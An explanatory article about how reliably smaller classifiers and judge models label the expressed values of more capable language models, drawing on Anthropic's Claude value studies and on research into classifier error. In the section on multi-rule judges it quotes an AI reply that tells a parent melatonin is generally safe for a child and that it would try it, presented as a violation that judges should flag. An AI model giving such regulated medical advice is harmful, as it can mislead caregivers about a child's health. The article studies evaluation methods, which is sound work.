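# Can smaller classifiers reliably measure the values of more capable language models?

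## What it means to measure a model's values with a classifier

People ask large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, many questions that have no single right answer. When a user asks whether to take a better-paid job far from family, the reply emphasises some considerations and leaves others out. Developers and outside auditors want to know which considerations the models favour. There are millions of these conversations, and many are private, so investigators use another language model to read them.

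The *measured model* writes replies to users, answers to test questions, or a record of its work as an agent. A second model, the *measuring model*, reads each text and assigns labels such as "honesty: present" or "tradition: absent". Investigators then count the labels and report how often a value appears, or whether it appears more often in one model's texts than in another's.

A *value classifier* is a model trained on texts that people have labelled. It gives each new text a probability for each value, and a threshold turns that probability into a yes or a no. A *judge* is a general language model that gets its instructions in a prompt. When the text is an AI agent's transcript and the label concerns misconduct, researchers usually call the measuring model a *monitor*, whether it is a judge or a classifier. The measuring model is often weaker than the model it measures. Anthropic's *Claude’s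 values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, compares three Claude models, two of them from the larger Opus line. According to the news site The Decoder, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels.

### Expressed values and held values

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) uses a practical definition of values as "normative considerations stated or demonstrated in model responses". A consideration is normative if it concerns what is good or what one ought to do, as opposed to what is the case. Values that appear in a model's text in this way are its *expressed values*.

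Readers have to interpret more when a model shows a value than when it states one. A model states a value if it writes that it is giving several perspectives because balanced information matters for a good decision, but if it only gives the perspectives, the reader has to infer that it values fairness. In another example from Huang and colleagues, a user complains that a job does not fit, and the assistant suggests reshaping the role. The reply doesn't mention personal agency, but a reader can reasonably infer that value from it. If the assistant had suggested using the job to build new skills, the label would have been professional growth.

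The result can depend on how much inference the instructions allow. Huang and colleagues ran two prompts on a conversation in which a user wanted shorter titles for products in an online shop. The prompt that allowed implied values returned helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence, while the one restricted to stated values returned none. Neither result is a mistake, and two measuring models may likewise disagree because one infers more than the other.

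A model may express a value without holding it. If a user asks for a prayer, religious devotion guides the response and so counts as an expressed value, but Huang and colleagues doubt that one could say the AI holds it. They also concede that conversations alone can never fully determine underlying values. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a model's values as a latent and stable structure of preferences that shows in its judgments across contexts. They looked for this structure by putting 150,000 survey-style queries to each of 106 models. Answers to the same subjective question often changed from one run to the next, but they varied around a centre that differed from model to model and resisted correction. A classifier that reads ordinary conversations lacks this survey design, so even with no labelling errors it would measure only what the texts express.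 Any conclusion about what the model holds would need further argument.

Several datasets in this field take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined basic values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. His original theory has ten values, including security, achievement, benevolence and tradition. A later version has 19, arranged in a circle so that neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict.

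### What "smaller" can mean

In its plainest sense, "smaller" means having fewer parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Developers of the leading commercial models mostly don't publish their parameter counts, and the count is only a rough guide to ability, since a recent small model may outperform an older large one. General ability, meaning how well a model does across a wide range of tasks, usually matters more. The *capability gap* is the difference in general ability between the measured model and the measuring model. A measuring model can also be at a disadvantage because it is given less information, such as one reply without the conversation around it, or an agent's actions without the reasoning that led to them.

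A model with fewer parameters can be better at labelling values than a larger one. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) compared models on sentences from news articles and party manifestos. Gemma-2-9B, a general language model with nine billion parameters, got the total number of value mentions wrong by 54% to 86%. A group of classifiers built on DeBERTa, a text-reading model with a small fraction of those parameters, came within 1% of the total. The researchers had helped the small classifiers by setting their thresholds to match how often human annotators used each label. People also wrote the sentences, so the result is little evidence about how well small classifiers label a strong AI model's text.

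Context can also make a weaker judge more accurate than a stronger one. A strong judge given only the reply is likely to treat an enthusiastic defence of a policy as something the model volunteered. A much weaker judge given the whole conversation can recognise that the user had asked for a campaign speech.

### Two kinds of error

A classifier can miss a value that is present or report one that is absent. Suppose a model has written 1,000 replies and the investigators know which of them express honesty. The table gives hypothetical counts for a classifier that labels all of them.

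| | Labelled "honesty" | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Replies that express honesty | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Replies that do not | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| All replies | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The *true positive rate* is the share of texts expressing the value that get the label, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of texts without the value that get the label, here 80 out of 800, or 10%. *Prevalence* is the share of all texts that express the value, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The measuring model would estimate prevalence at 24%, because it labels 240 texts. It classifies 88% of the replies correctly, but 80 of its 240 honesty labels, or one in three, are wrong.

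### Catching, counting and comparing

Whether error rates like these are good enough depends on what the investigators want from the labels.

Sometimes an auditor wants to catch a single expression, such as a rare reply that endorses domination or cruelty. A classifier with a low true positive rate is likely to miss it. The false positive rate matters just as much, because the value is rare. Huang and colleagues found that most of the undesirable values in their data, such as "amorality", occurred about 0.01% of the time. At that prevalence, 300,000 conversations contain about 30 real cases. A classifier with a false positive rate of only 1% would also flag about 3,000 conversations that don't express the value, and somebody would have to read through them to find the real cases.

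Estimating prevalence is a different task, and in one respect an easier one, because no individual label has to be right. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) points out that misses and false labels can cancel out. If the measuring model in the table had made 40 false labels instead of 80, it would have arrived at the correct count of 200 while still mislabeling 80 replies. But this balance is fragile. A classifier that tends to produce more false labels than misses tends to overstate prevalence, and one that tends to produce more misses tends to understate it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes this as the count inheriting the classifier's bias.

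A highly accurate classifier can still give the wrong count. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that looks for solar panels in satellite pictures of roofs. It correctly identifies 98% of the roofs with panels and 97% of those without. In a town of 1,000 houses, 100 of them with panels, it finds 98 of the 100 and wrongly adds 27 others, an overcount of 25%. In a city ten times the size with the same share of panels, the overcount is still 25%. The paper also shows that, for any fixed pair of error rates, the plain count is right on average at only one prevalence, which is one third for the rates in the table.

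A classifier's error rates may also change when the texts it is used on differ from the texts it was trained on. Researchers call this difference *distribution shift*. According to *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which describes a public competition in estimating prevalence, counting labels becomes less accurate as this shift grows. The shift is considerable when a value classifier trained on newspaper sentences is used on a chat assistant's output.

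Comparing two models also requires the classifier to err in the same way on both. Yeste and Rosso demonstrate that equal error rates shrink a real difference between the models, while unequal rates can create a difference where there is none. Equal rates are hard to achieve because models differ in style as well as in values. If one model states its concern for honesty and another applies that concern in its advice without mentioning it, a classifier that relies on explicit statements will rank the first model higher on honesty.

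So a classifier can be called reliable only for a particular task. The one in the table is poor at flagging individual cases, since a third of its flags are wrong, and it overcounts by a fifth. It might still rank two models correctly.

### Readers disagree about values

Filling in the table requires knowing which replies really express honesty. In practice that knowledge comes from *human labels*, which people assign by reading the replies, and people often interpret the same reply differently.

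*Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) discusses an argument, taken from a public dataset, that a multi-party system "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One reader connects it with universalism, because such a system can give everyone equal opportunities. Another connects it with achievement and personal security, because a system with more parties may solve problems better and so keep citizens safer. Both readings are reasonable, but if the dataset keeps only the majority's label, it loses the other reading, and a classifier that predicts that reading is scored as wrong.

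*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of this kind. After a short training and a qualifying test, 1,079 Americans rated 5,211 posts from the social network X for all 19 of Schwartz's values. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it found concern for equality in it, and nobody found tradition. They disagreed about humility, which some found because they read the post as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from a person's appearance. Across all posts, the correlation between two people's rankings of the values averaged 0.201, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Without special training, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, agreed slightly less with the human raters than they did with each other, at 0.165.

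The 0.201 figure probably overstates how much people disagree. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero, and Epstein and colleagues note that a small change in one rating can then reshuffle the whole ranking. The calculation also drops any pair of raters who both see no values in a post, though they agree completely. On a simpler measure from the same study, one person's rating differed from the consensus of the others by an average of 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 6. That is still a lot of disagreement among people who had just had the values explained to them.

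For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and societal security, people who held the value themselves were more likely to see it in a post. The choice of annotators therefore affects what counts as a correct label, and so does the way a project organises them. In the corpus that Yeste and Rosso used, a separate team annotated each of nine languages. Agreement before a final review was 0.486 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, and it ranged from 0.340 to 0.680 between languages. In the end, 30% of the French and English sentences had labels, compared with 86% of the Hebrew ones. Differences between the texts may explain some of that gap, but the teams' habits surely contributed. The reviewers also kept only the dominant values of each sentence, so if a classifier finds a value that is present but secondary, it counts as a false positive.

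Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) make a more radical criticism in *Value Portrait*. They asked people how similar texts from two labelled datasets, ValueNet and FULCRA, were to their own thoughts, and compared the answers with the people's scores on a standard values questionnaire. One might expect people who prize achievement to identify with a text labelled "achievement", but only 5% of the ValueNet items and 10% of the FULCRA items behaved as their labels predicted. Han and colleagues attribute the rest to the annotators' biases and stereotypes. This is a serious problem for inferring held values from text. It is less of a problem for labelling expressed values, since a speech can plainly appeal to tradition without traditional people identifying with it.

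Human labels are still useful. Epstein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the posts that people had agreed about most, and its correlation with individual raters rose to 0.294. That is well above the correlation between two people and about as good as the averaged opinion of eight or more, so people evidently share a reading that a model can learn. But when a measuring model's answer differs from a human label, we can't tell from the label alone whether the model has missed something or has found a reading that other people would accept.

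### Two expectations

There are decent reasons to think that a smaller classifier is good enough. Recognising a value in a finished text is probably easier than writing a persuasive case for it, just as many people can follow a speech they could not have written. Studies of expressed values also usually pool thousands of labels, so random errors tend to average out.

The opposing worry is that the classifier's mistakes will not be random. A capable model can express a value through its choice of examples, attribute it to unnamed others, or soften it by *hedging*, with words like "perhaps" or "some would say". A weaker classifier may catch blunt expressions of the value but miss these subtler ones. Its misses would then be concentrated in the more capable model's texts, and adding more text would not correct the count.

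## Claude Sonnet labelling the values of Claude Opus

Anthropic has twice used a Claude Sonnet model to label the values in hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude. Both times, some of the text came from the larger Opus models. The published checks on the labels use much smaller samples, and none compares how accurately Sonnet labels Opus's text with how accurately it labels its own.

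### Open-ended labels in 2025

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude between 18 and 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the replies in 91% of them. Many conversations give Claude little reason to express values, so Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, first rated each one on a four-level scale from purely objective to purely subjective. A question about the capital of France belongs at level 1, a request for a workout routine at level 3, and a question about whether to change careers at level 4. The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations (44%) rated 3 or 4.

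Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation. The researchers prompted it to look for places where the assistant endorsed the user's values, promoted values through its own choices, brought in considerations the user hadn't mentioned, or redirected a request. Sonnet wrote two or three sentences of reasoning, then listed values in one to four words each, or wrote "none". It had no fixed list to choose from. To protect privacy, the researchers dropped any label that appeared in only one or a few conversations, which left 3,307 distinct values. Sonnet named an average of four values per conversation and found none in only 1.4%.

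Sonnet chose its own labels, so it could identify values that few researchers would have thought to list, such as "filial piety" and "architectural clarity". This freedom also makes the counts hard to interpret. "Technical excellence", "technical competence" and "technical precision" were all common labels, and a reply that received one might easily have received another. If Sonnet favoured one synonym when labelling Opus's replies and another when labelling Sonnet's, the two models would seem to differ even if they didn't. A missing label doesn't show that a value was absent, because Sonnet may never have checked for it.

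Sonnet also inferred most of the values it labelled. With the ordinary prompt, it found helpfulness in 23.4% of conversations and professionalism in 22.9%. When the researchers restricted it to values that the assistant stated outright, even a prominent value like intellectual honesty appeared in only 2.6%. The assistant stated its values more often when it resisted or reframed what the user wanted. In routine, supportive exchanges, which are far more common, the measuring model usually has to infer them.

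### Eighty reviewed conversations

Nobody at Anthropic read the sampled conversations. Six reviewers instead checked the method on conversations that users had submitted as feedback, which may well be more extreme than ordinary ones. They found that Haiku's subjectivity filter had classified 97.8% of 90 conversations correctly, and they accepted Sonnet's account of the assistant's values in 79 of 80 conversations (98.8%).

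That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a plausible list of values with a plausible justification is easy to approve. Huang and colleagues didn't expect reviewers to choose the same words as Sonnet, so they didn't require a match. They told reviewers to think of the values they would have named, check that Sonnet's list covered them, and check that its reasoning inferred neither too much nor too little. But the researchers describe no step in which reviewers wrote down their own list before seeing Sonnet's.

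In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a chatbot to prove that currency trading is forbidden in Islam. The chatbot declines to take a position, summarises two scholarly views and recommends asking a qualified scholar. Sonnet labelled the chatbot's values as epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. All four seem right. A reader who hadn't seen Sonnet's list might also have written "caution", since the chatbot avoids a controversial ruling, but few reviewers would reject the list for leaving it out.

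An approval rate therefore can't be used as a true positive rate, which requires someone to identify the values in a text without seeing the labels. Suppose every reply expressed five values and Sonnet always listed four of them. Reviewers who thought four out of five was good coverage would approve every list, and the approval rate would be 100% even though Sonnet had missed a fifth of the values.

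The sample is also small for the number of values. At about four labels per conversation, the reviewers saw roughly 320 labels, but the study reports 3,307 values, so most values can't have come up once. Huang and colleagues also didn't test whether the reviewers agreed with each other, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Such a test would have helped, because people who label values independently often disagree, as the ratings collected by Epstein and colleagues show. Given that much disagreement, a score of 98.8% probably means that reviewers accepted many lists they wouldn't have written themselves.

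The reviewers agreed with Sonnet less often when it had to choose a single answer. Sonnet also classified how the assistant responded to the user's values, choosing one of seven options such as "strong support", "mild resistance" and "reframing". The reviewers agreed with its choice in 90.0% of conversations, with a margin of error of 6.7 percentage points. Part of the drop may come from the difficulty of the question, but it is also much easier to reject a single wrong category than to notice that something is missing from an open list.

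Huang and colleagues report that reviewers had the most trouble with response types when a conversation contained subtle or mixed signals about values. Reviewers also found it hard to distinguish an assistant's ordinary helpfulness from cases where it went out of its way to help. Persuasive writing was also difficult. When a user asked for a value-laden social media post, Sonnet often labelled the assistant as strongly supporting the user's values, although the assistant may only have been doing the task. One would expect a weaker model to have trouble labelling a stronger model's output in cases like these. The study gives one overall score for the 80 conversations and no separate score for the difficult ones.

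### Sonnet's first reading of Opus

Huang and colleagues already compared models in their 2025 study, using 9,218 subjective conversations with Claude 3 Opus and 301,753 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside the main sample.

Opus appeared to have stronger opinions than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It strongly supported the user's values in 43.8% of conversations, compared with 27.8% for Sonnet, and strongly resisted them in 9.5%, compared with 3.0%. But the most common individual values appeared less often in Opus's conversations. Sonnet found helpfulness in 24.0% of its own conversations and 10.5% of those with Opus.

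The lower overall counts for Opus probably result in large part from what people used it for, since academic papers and fiction together made up about a third of its tasks. If Sonnet had instead missed more of the values in Opus's text, the counts should also have been lower when the researchers compared similar tasks. In software development, however, Sonnet found helpfulness in 17.5% of Opus's conversations and 9.0% of those in the main sample, and it also found thoroughness and clarity more often in Opus's conversations.

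However, this comparison provides little evidence about the effect of a capability gap. Opus was the larger line, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was newer than Claude 3 Opus and did better on most standard benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the weaker model only when it labelled its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The value profiles of these two models were nearly the same, sharing eight of the ten most common values. The models may really have been that similar, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have assigned the values it usually named, whichever model had written the text. It is impossible to tell which without human labels for both models.

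### 339 values and four axes

For the study published in July 2026, Anthropic replaced the open-ended labels with a fixed list. Its researchers grouped the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones. They then sampled 309,815 conversations about subjective tasks, split evenly across Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and across the 20 most common languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each model in each language. Sonnet 4.6 labelled each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation, making about 105 million decisions.

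The fixed list solves the problem of synonyms, and when a listed value is absent, the measuring model has chosen not to apply it. But the list came from values that Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified in early 2025, mostly in its own conversations. If only Opus 4.7 expresses a value and no earlier label covers it, Sonnet 4.6 can't record it, however well it understands the conversation.

To make 339 values manageable, Anthropic looked for values that tend to occur together. Replies labelled "warm" were often also labelled "encouraging" and "positive", and less often "rigorous" or "accurate". Dimensionality reduction, a statistical technique, turns such patterns into axes. In effect, each value gets a weight on each axis, and the weights of a conversation's labels add up to its position on that axis. The four main axes run from deference to caution, from warmth to rigor, from depth to brevity, and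 from candor to execution, meaning polished and confident delivery. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the last two pairs aren't true opposites, since a conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candor and execution.

After Anthropic's statistical controls, the axes together capture about 15% of the remaining variation in the labels. The other 85% mixes real differences between conversations with labelling mistakes, in unknown proportions. The axes may also partly reflect labelling mistakes. If Sonnet 4.6 tends to label a reply as encouraging whenever it labels it as warm, the two labels will occur together even in replies that are only warm.

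Anthropic then averaged the positions of each model's conversations. The table gives the published averages for three of the axes, in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual conversations spread around that mean.

| | Deference or caution | Warmth or rigor | Depth or brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14 towards deference | 0.17 towards warmth | 0.14 towards brevity |
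| Opus 4.6 | 0.09 towards deference | 0.10 towards rigor | 0.08 towards brevity |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.24 towards caution | no figure published | 0.23 towards depth |

These differences are small, as Anthropic acknowledges. On the first axis, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 are 0.38 standard deviations apart. If positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With around 100,000 conversations per model, the gap is too large to be due to chance, but labelling errors could explain it if Sonnet made them at different rates for different models.

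Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed, so that a model wouldn't look cautious merely because people asked it riskier questions. But the labels for users' values came from the same process as the labels for Claude's, so mistakes in them weaken that control. None of the controls accounts for how the models write. A model that explains its reasoning at length gives the measuring model more text in which to find values, which might explain some of Opus 4.7's extra depth and caution.

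### Checks on the 2026 labels

The Decoder reports two checks on the labels: a manual review, for which it gives no figures, and a test on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. The translation test is sensible because the content of a conversation should stay much the same in translation, so if Sonnet finds more warmth in the Hindi version than in the English one, the difference must come from the labelling or the translation. The Decoder adds that, even after this test, Anthropic does not rule out some remaining bias between languages.

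Anthropic also argues that the match between the axes and people's impressions of the models suggests that the labels are "tracking something real about how the models actually behave". Users have commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models. Staff describe it as relatively transparent, honest and humble, and describe Opus 4.6 as brief. The post that launched Sonnet 4.6 called it warm, honest and prosocial.

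The match between users' opinions and Sonnet's labels is some evidence that the labels are reliable, because users formed their opinions from their own conversations, without seeing any labels. Such a match would be unlikely if the labels had been mostly noise or had reversed the order of the models.

But much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, described their characters and then measured them. As The Decoder points out, the match is therefore not an independent check. Anthropic's staff also knew which model they were describing. A fairer test would show people replies without the model's name and ask them to place each reply on the axes.

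The match is also looser than Anthropic suggests. Its article describes Opus 4.7 as known for rigor and as leaning furthest towards rigor of the three models. But the three samples are equal in size, so the averages on each axis should sum to zero, as they do on the other two axes in the table, apart from rounding. On the axis from warmth to rigor, that would put Opus 4.7 at about 0.07 towards rigor, slightly below Opus 4.6 at 0.10, unless the published averages involve some weighting that the article doesn't mention. The launch post also listed honesty as one of three traits of Sonnet 4.6, but candor isn't among the leanings that Anthropic reports for that model. This may only mean that Sonnet 4.6 is honest without being more so than the other two models, since the axes show relative positions.

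A deeper problem is that users and Sonnet may be responding to the same conspicuous features. Casual users and almost any measuring model can detect when Opus 4.7 adds an unprompted warning or admits that it might be wrong. Their agreement is decent evidence that the labels rank the models correctly on such obvious traits, but little evidence about values that a reply only implies, because users would tend to overlook those too.

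### Accuracy on each model's text

Before trusting the comparison between models, we would want to know whether Sonnet 4.6 labels Opus's replies as accurately as its own. Neither Anthropic's article nor The Decoder's account mentions such a check, and Huang and colleagues didn't report one in 2025. They did warn that Claude might be predisposed to find helpfulness in Claude's text, but also noted that a Claude model might understand better than an outsider what another Claude was trying to do. Both effects could be stronger when Sonnet labels its own replies, because model judges can favour text that resembles their own.

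For the missing check, reviewers would label conversations from each model for a few important values, without seeing Sonnet's answers or the model's name, and then calculate Sonnet's true and false positive rates for each model separately. This would require a lot of reading. Suppose Sonnet identifies 80% of cautious replies in its own conversations but only 70% in Opus's. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, reviewers would need about 290 cautious replies from each model. If 15% of replies express caution, they would have to read over 1,900 conversations per model for that one value. A review of 80 conversations can show that a method isn't badly broken, but it is too small to detect a difference of this kind.

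A version modelled on the translation test would need less human judgement. Researchers could have Opus 4.7 rewrite several hundred of Sonnet 4.6's replies in its own style while keeping their content, then compare Sonnet's labels before and after. If Sonnet labelled many more of the rewritten replies as cautious, readers would have to decide whether Opus had added caution or Sonnet had mislabelled a style of writing as a value, but they would only need to check the replies whose labels had changed.

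The omission matters more when the capability gap is larger. Sonnet 4.6 and the two Opus models belong to the same family and are close enough in ability that Sonnet can surely follow nearly everything Opus writes to an ordinary user. So its labels may be almost equally good for all three. But that is an assumption, and researchers using a much smaller measuring model couldn't make it.

### Long lists of labels

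Accuracy may also depend on how many labels a model has to assign at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judge models 500 exchanges between users and AI models, along with 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Each judge checked the replies against one rule at a time, and also against all 57 at once, giving a verdict on every rule in a single response.

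Depending on the judge, verdicts shifted by a statistically significant amount for between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules. Nearly all the shifts were towards leniency, with the judge finding fewer violations when a rule was part of the long list than when it was alone. Liao and colleagues describe an exchange in which a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI replied that melatonin was generally considered safe and that it would try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found no major violations when given all 57 rules.

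The researchers also compared a judge's verdict on the whole set of rules with what its separate verdicts on each rule implied. The two conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges when there were two rules, and in 40% to 80% when there were 57. Part of this increase is expected, because a single violation breaks the set and each extra rule judged separately adds another chance of a false alarm. The shifts on individual rules don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

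This applies to Anthropic's 339 values only if Sonnet 4.6 had to label many of them together, and Anthropic doesn't say in its article whether it did. Asking about each value separately would have required about 105 million requests, each including a whole conversation, so Anthropic probably grouped values to reduce the cost, but the groups could have been small. The 2025 study is unaffected because its prompt contained no list.

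If Sonnet did get a long list, there would be good reason to worry. All six judges became more lenient on rules such as "Be concise and conversational", "Express uncertainty" and "Be warm", which are similar to Anthropic's brevity, candor and warmth. Making a judge write out a verdict for every rule, much as Anthropic's present-or-absent labels do, did not reliably help. Liao and colleagues found that it made three judges more consistent but made Claude Haiku 5.5 and one other judge less consistent.

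It is harder to say whether Sonnet would mark too many values as present or too few. A judge with 57 rules may overlook things, and if so, Sonnet with 339 values would mark too few. But a judge that is lenient on "Be warm" accepts a lukewarm reply as warm enough, and if Sonnet were lenient in this way, it would mark too many. Liao and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with, so the stricter separate verdicts aren't necessarily better, although they cite an earlier study by Pan and colleagues that got better results from separate requests.

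Anthropic could settle this for its own data with a small test. Sonnet 4.6 could relabel a thousand conversations from each of the three models, checking one at a time for the values that weigh most on the axes. If all three models' positions shifted by the same amount, the length of the list couldn't explain the differences between them. If Opus 4.7 shifted more than Sonnet 4.6, some of its apparent caution or depth would have come from the way Anthropic asked the question.

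## Small value classifiers on unfamiliar text

Claude Sonnet labelled values from a prompt, using its general ability. Researchers who want a much smaller measuring model usually train a value classifier instead. These classifiers often beat much larger prompted models on text that resembles their training examples. Their accuracy on other text may hold up or drop sharply, and a new AI model's replies can differ a lot from those examples.

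### The case for training a small model

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, trained a classifier called ValueLlama from Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Given a short statement and a named value, ValueLlama classifies whether the statement relates to the value (relevance). It also labels the statement as supporting the value, opposing it, or able to do either depending on context (valence). For example, the statement that everyone deserves equal rights is relevant to universalism and supports it, while the remark that only timid people follow rules is relevant to conformity and opposes it.

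The researchers tested ValueLlama on 200 questionnaire items linked to 50 values that they had kept out of its training. It scored 90.0% on relevance and 91.5% on valence. GPT-4 Turbo, a far more capable general model at the time, scored 79.8% and 87.5%. Kaleido, an earlier model built for the same two tasks, scored 83.5% and 82.5%.

ValueLlama's lead on relevance is substantial. Its lead over GPT-4 Turbo on valence is eight items out of 200, which could easily be chance, and a program that always answered "supports" would have scored 73% on valence. The values in the test were new to ValueLlama, but the items came from ValueBench, which also supplied training examples, so their style was familiar. The items were also short and explicit. To measure a long text, Ye and colleagues first use GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general model, to split it into self-contained statements, and ValueLlama labels only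 those statements.

### Familiar, reworded and new text

*CLAVE* (Yao, Yi and Xie, 2024) sets a harder test with ValEval, a benchmark of more than 13,000 labelled pairs of a text and a value. It covers 14 categories of social risk, such as hate speech and financial crime, Schwartz's ten basic values, and the five moral concerns in the psychological theory of moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). For social risks, the measuring model only has to judge whether a reply carries the risk. For the other two systems, it chooses between "adheres to", "opposes" and "not related".

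The researchers trained several small models on about 100 examples per label for each value, then tested them on three kinds of text. Familiar items came from the same source as the training examples. Reworded items were familiar texts that another language model had either rephrased without changing their value or edited slightly to reverse the label. New items came from different datasets with different scenarios.

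The table gives accuracy in percent. The large model that worked from a plain prompt appears to be GPT-4, based on the paper's description of the benchmark and its worked examples, though its name isn't given in the results. CLAVE combines GPT-4 with a small trained model, here Mistral-7B. The crowd workers labelled the test items, but the reference labels did not come from them.

| Test items | Prompted GPT-4 | Trained Mistral-7B | Trained Llama-2-7B | CLAVE | Crowd workers |
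|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Social risks, familiar | 84.89 | 88.57 | 83.57 | 88.36 | 86.00 |
| Social risks, reworded | 81.20 | 76.50 | 68.61 | 83.99 | 86.00 |
| Social risks, new | 89.60 | 53.51 | 22.43 | 88.65 | 89.18 |
| Schwartz, familiar | 53.79 | 76.29 | 64.26 | 75.26 | 60.21 |
| Schwartz, reworded | 68.13 | 70.89 | 58.83 | 75.05 | 68.65 |
| Schwartz, new | 71.62 | 76.19 | 77.69 | 82.45 | 88.91 |
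| Moral foundations, familiar | 51.58 | 56.13 | 54.26 | 57.38 | 56.11 |
| Moral foundations, reworded | 76.66 | 93.66 | 93.33 | 88.67 | 82.66 |
| Moral foundations, new | 39.84 | 48.02 | 51.76 | 49.27 | 49.25 |

Training helped most on familiar Schwartz items, where Mistral-7B beat GPT-4 by more than 22 points and the crowd workers by 16. The reference labels came from annotators with degrees in psychology or related fields. Mistral-7B had probably learned how they applied Schwartz's definitions, which neither GPT-4 nor the crowd workers had been taught.

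On new social-risk items the order reversed, with Mistral-7B scoring 53.51% and Llama-2-7B scoring 22.43%. Random guessing between the two possible labels would score about 50%, so Mistral-7B did little better than chance, and Llama-2-7B must have been applying a rule that was systematically wrong for these texts.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the small models may have learned to associate dangerous topics with dangerous replies. Llama-2-7B correctly labelled a reply that answered a question about anonymous threats with advice to talk calmly, but it mislabelled a reply that flatly refused to discuss poisoning someone. If the models had learned this rule and the new set was full of refusals, they would have marked many safe replies as risky. This is a guess, since the published scores don't separate missed risks from false alarms. But it would explain why the same models did well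 on new Schwartz items. Yao and colleagues took those items from the same dataset of questions and replies, but the Schwartz training examples did contain refusals.

Rewording caused smaller losses. In another example, Llama-2-7B correctly labelled a reply that began by advising an angry user to take a break and regroup, but mislabelled it when the same advice was reworded as taking a moment to relax and reassess. Such errors matter when comparing models, because models often give similar advice in different words.

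### Where the small models held up

The results on new items from the other two value systems are evidence against a general collapse in performance. All the small trained models beat plainly prompted GPT-4 on these items, including GPT-2-Large, a 774-million-parameter model released in 2019. On the new Schwartz items, GPT-2-Large scored 77.36% and GPT-4 scored 71.62%.

The Schwartz result may be partly an artefact of the test. With each of three more elaborate prompting methods, large models scored exactly 82.35% on the new items, after scoring between 16% and 41% on the familiar ones. Identical scores from different methods suggest that most of the new items shared a label. If so, a model could do well by choosing that label almost every time. On the new moral-foundations items, Llama-2-7B scored 12 points higher than GPT-4, but both Llama-2-7B and the crowd workers were right only about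 half the time.

It is also hard to predict from the texts when a classifier will fail. Yao and colleagues measured how closely the vocabulary of each test set matched the training texts, on a scale where 1 means identical. The new social-risk items scored 0.51 and the new moral-foundations items 0.52, yet Llama-2-7B did very poorly on the social-risk items and better than GPT-4 on the moral-foundations items. If a model's replies look unlike the training examples, an auditor has reason to check the classifier, but has to label some of the replies by hand to learn whether it works.

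More training examples of the same kind don't always help. When the researchers raised the number of examples per label from 10 to 100, Llama-2-7B improved on familiar text but sometimes got worse on new scenarios. They attribute the decline to overfitting, or learning details of the training examples that don't apply elsewhere. *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, also from 2024, described the same problem in earlier moral classifiers.

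### Dividing the work between two models

CLAVE uses two models so that the small one never has to classify unfamiliar wording. GPT-4 first reads the scenario and the reply and describes the relevant behaviour in a short, general phrase, which Yao and colleagues call a value concept. For both versions of the advice to the angry user, the concept was "Recommending a measured and calm approach to address non-compliance". The system then compares this phrase with concepts from the training examples and, if one is similar enough, uses that one instead. Finally, the small model chooses a label based on the concept and the definition of the value.

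When another model first extracted the concepts from each reply, Llama-2-7B's score on new social-risk items rose from 22.43% to 85.41%. On familiar Schwartz items, CLAVE with Mistral-7B scored only one point lower than Mistral-7B alone. So the small models could apply the annotators' definitions well once they had the extracted concepts. Using ChatGPT to extract the concepts also helped considerably, even though it was much worse than GPT-4 at labelling values.

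The *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), a platform for comparing language models' values, adopted CLAVE for this reason. Its developers judged that small trained models alone could not handle varied expressions of a value, and that strong general models were biased towards common values.

CLAVE still needs a capable measuring model. If GPT-4 overlooks an implied value, the small model can't detect it, because it isn't given the reply. The matching step can also lose meaning when it replaces an unusual concept with the nearest familiar one.

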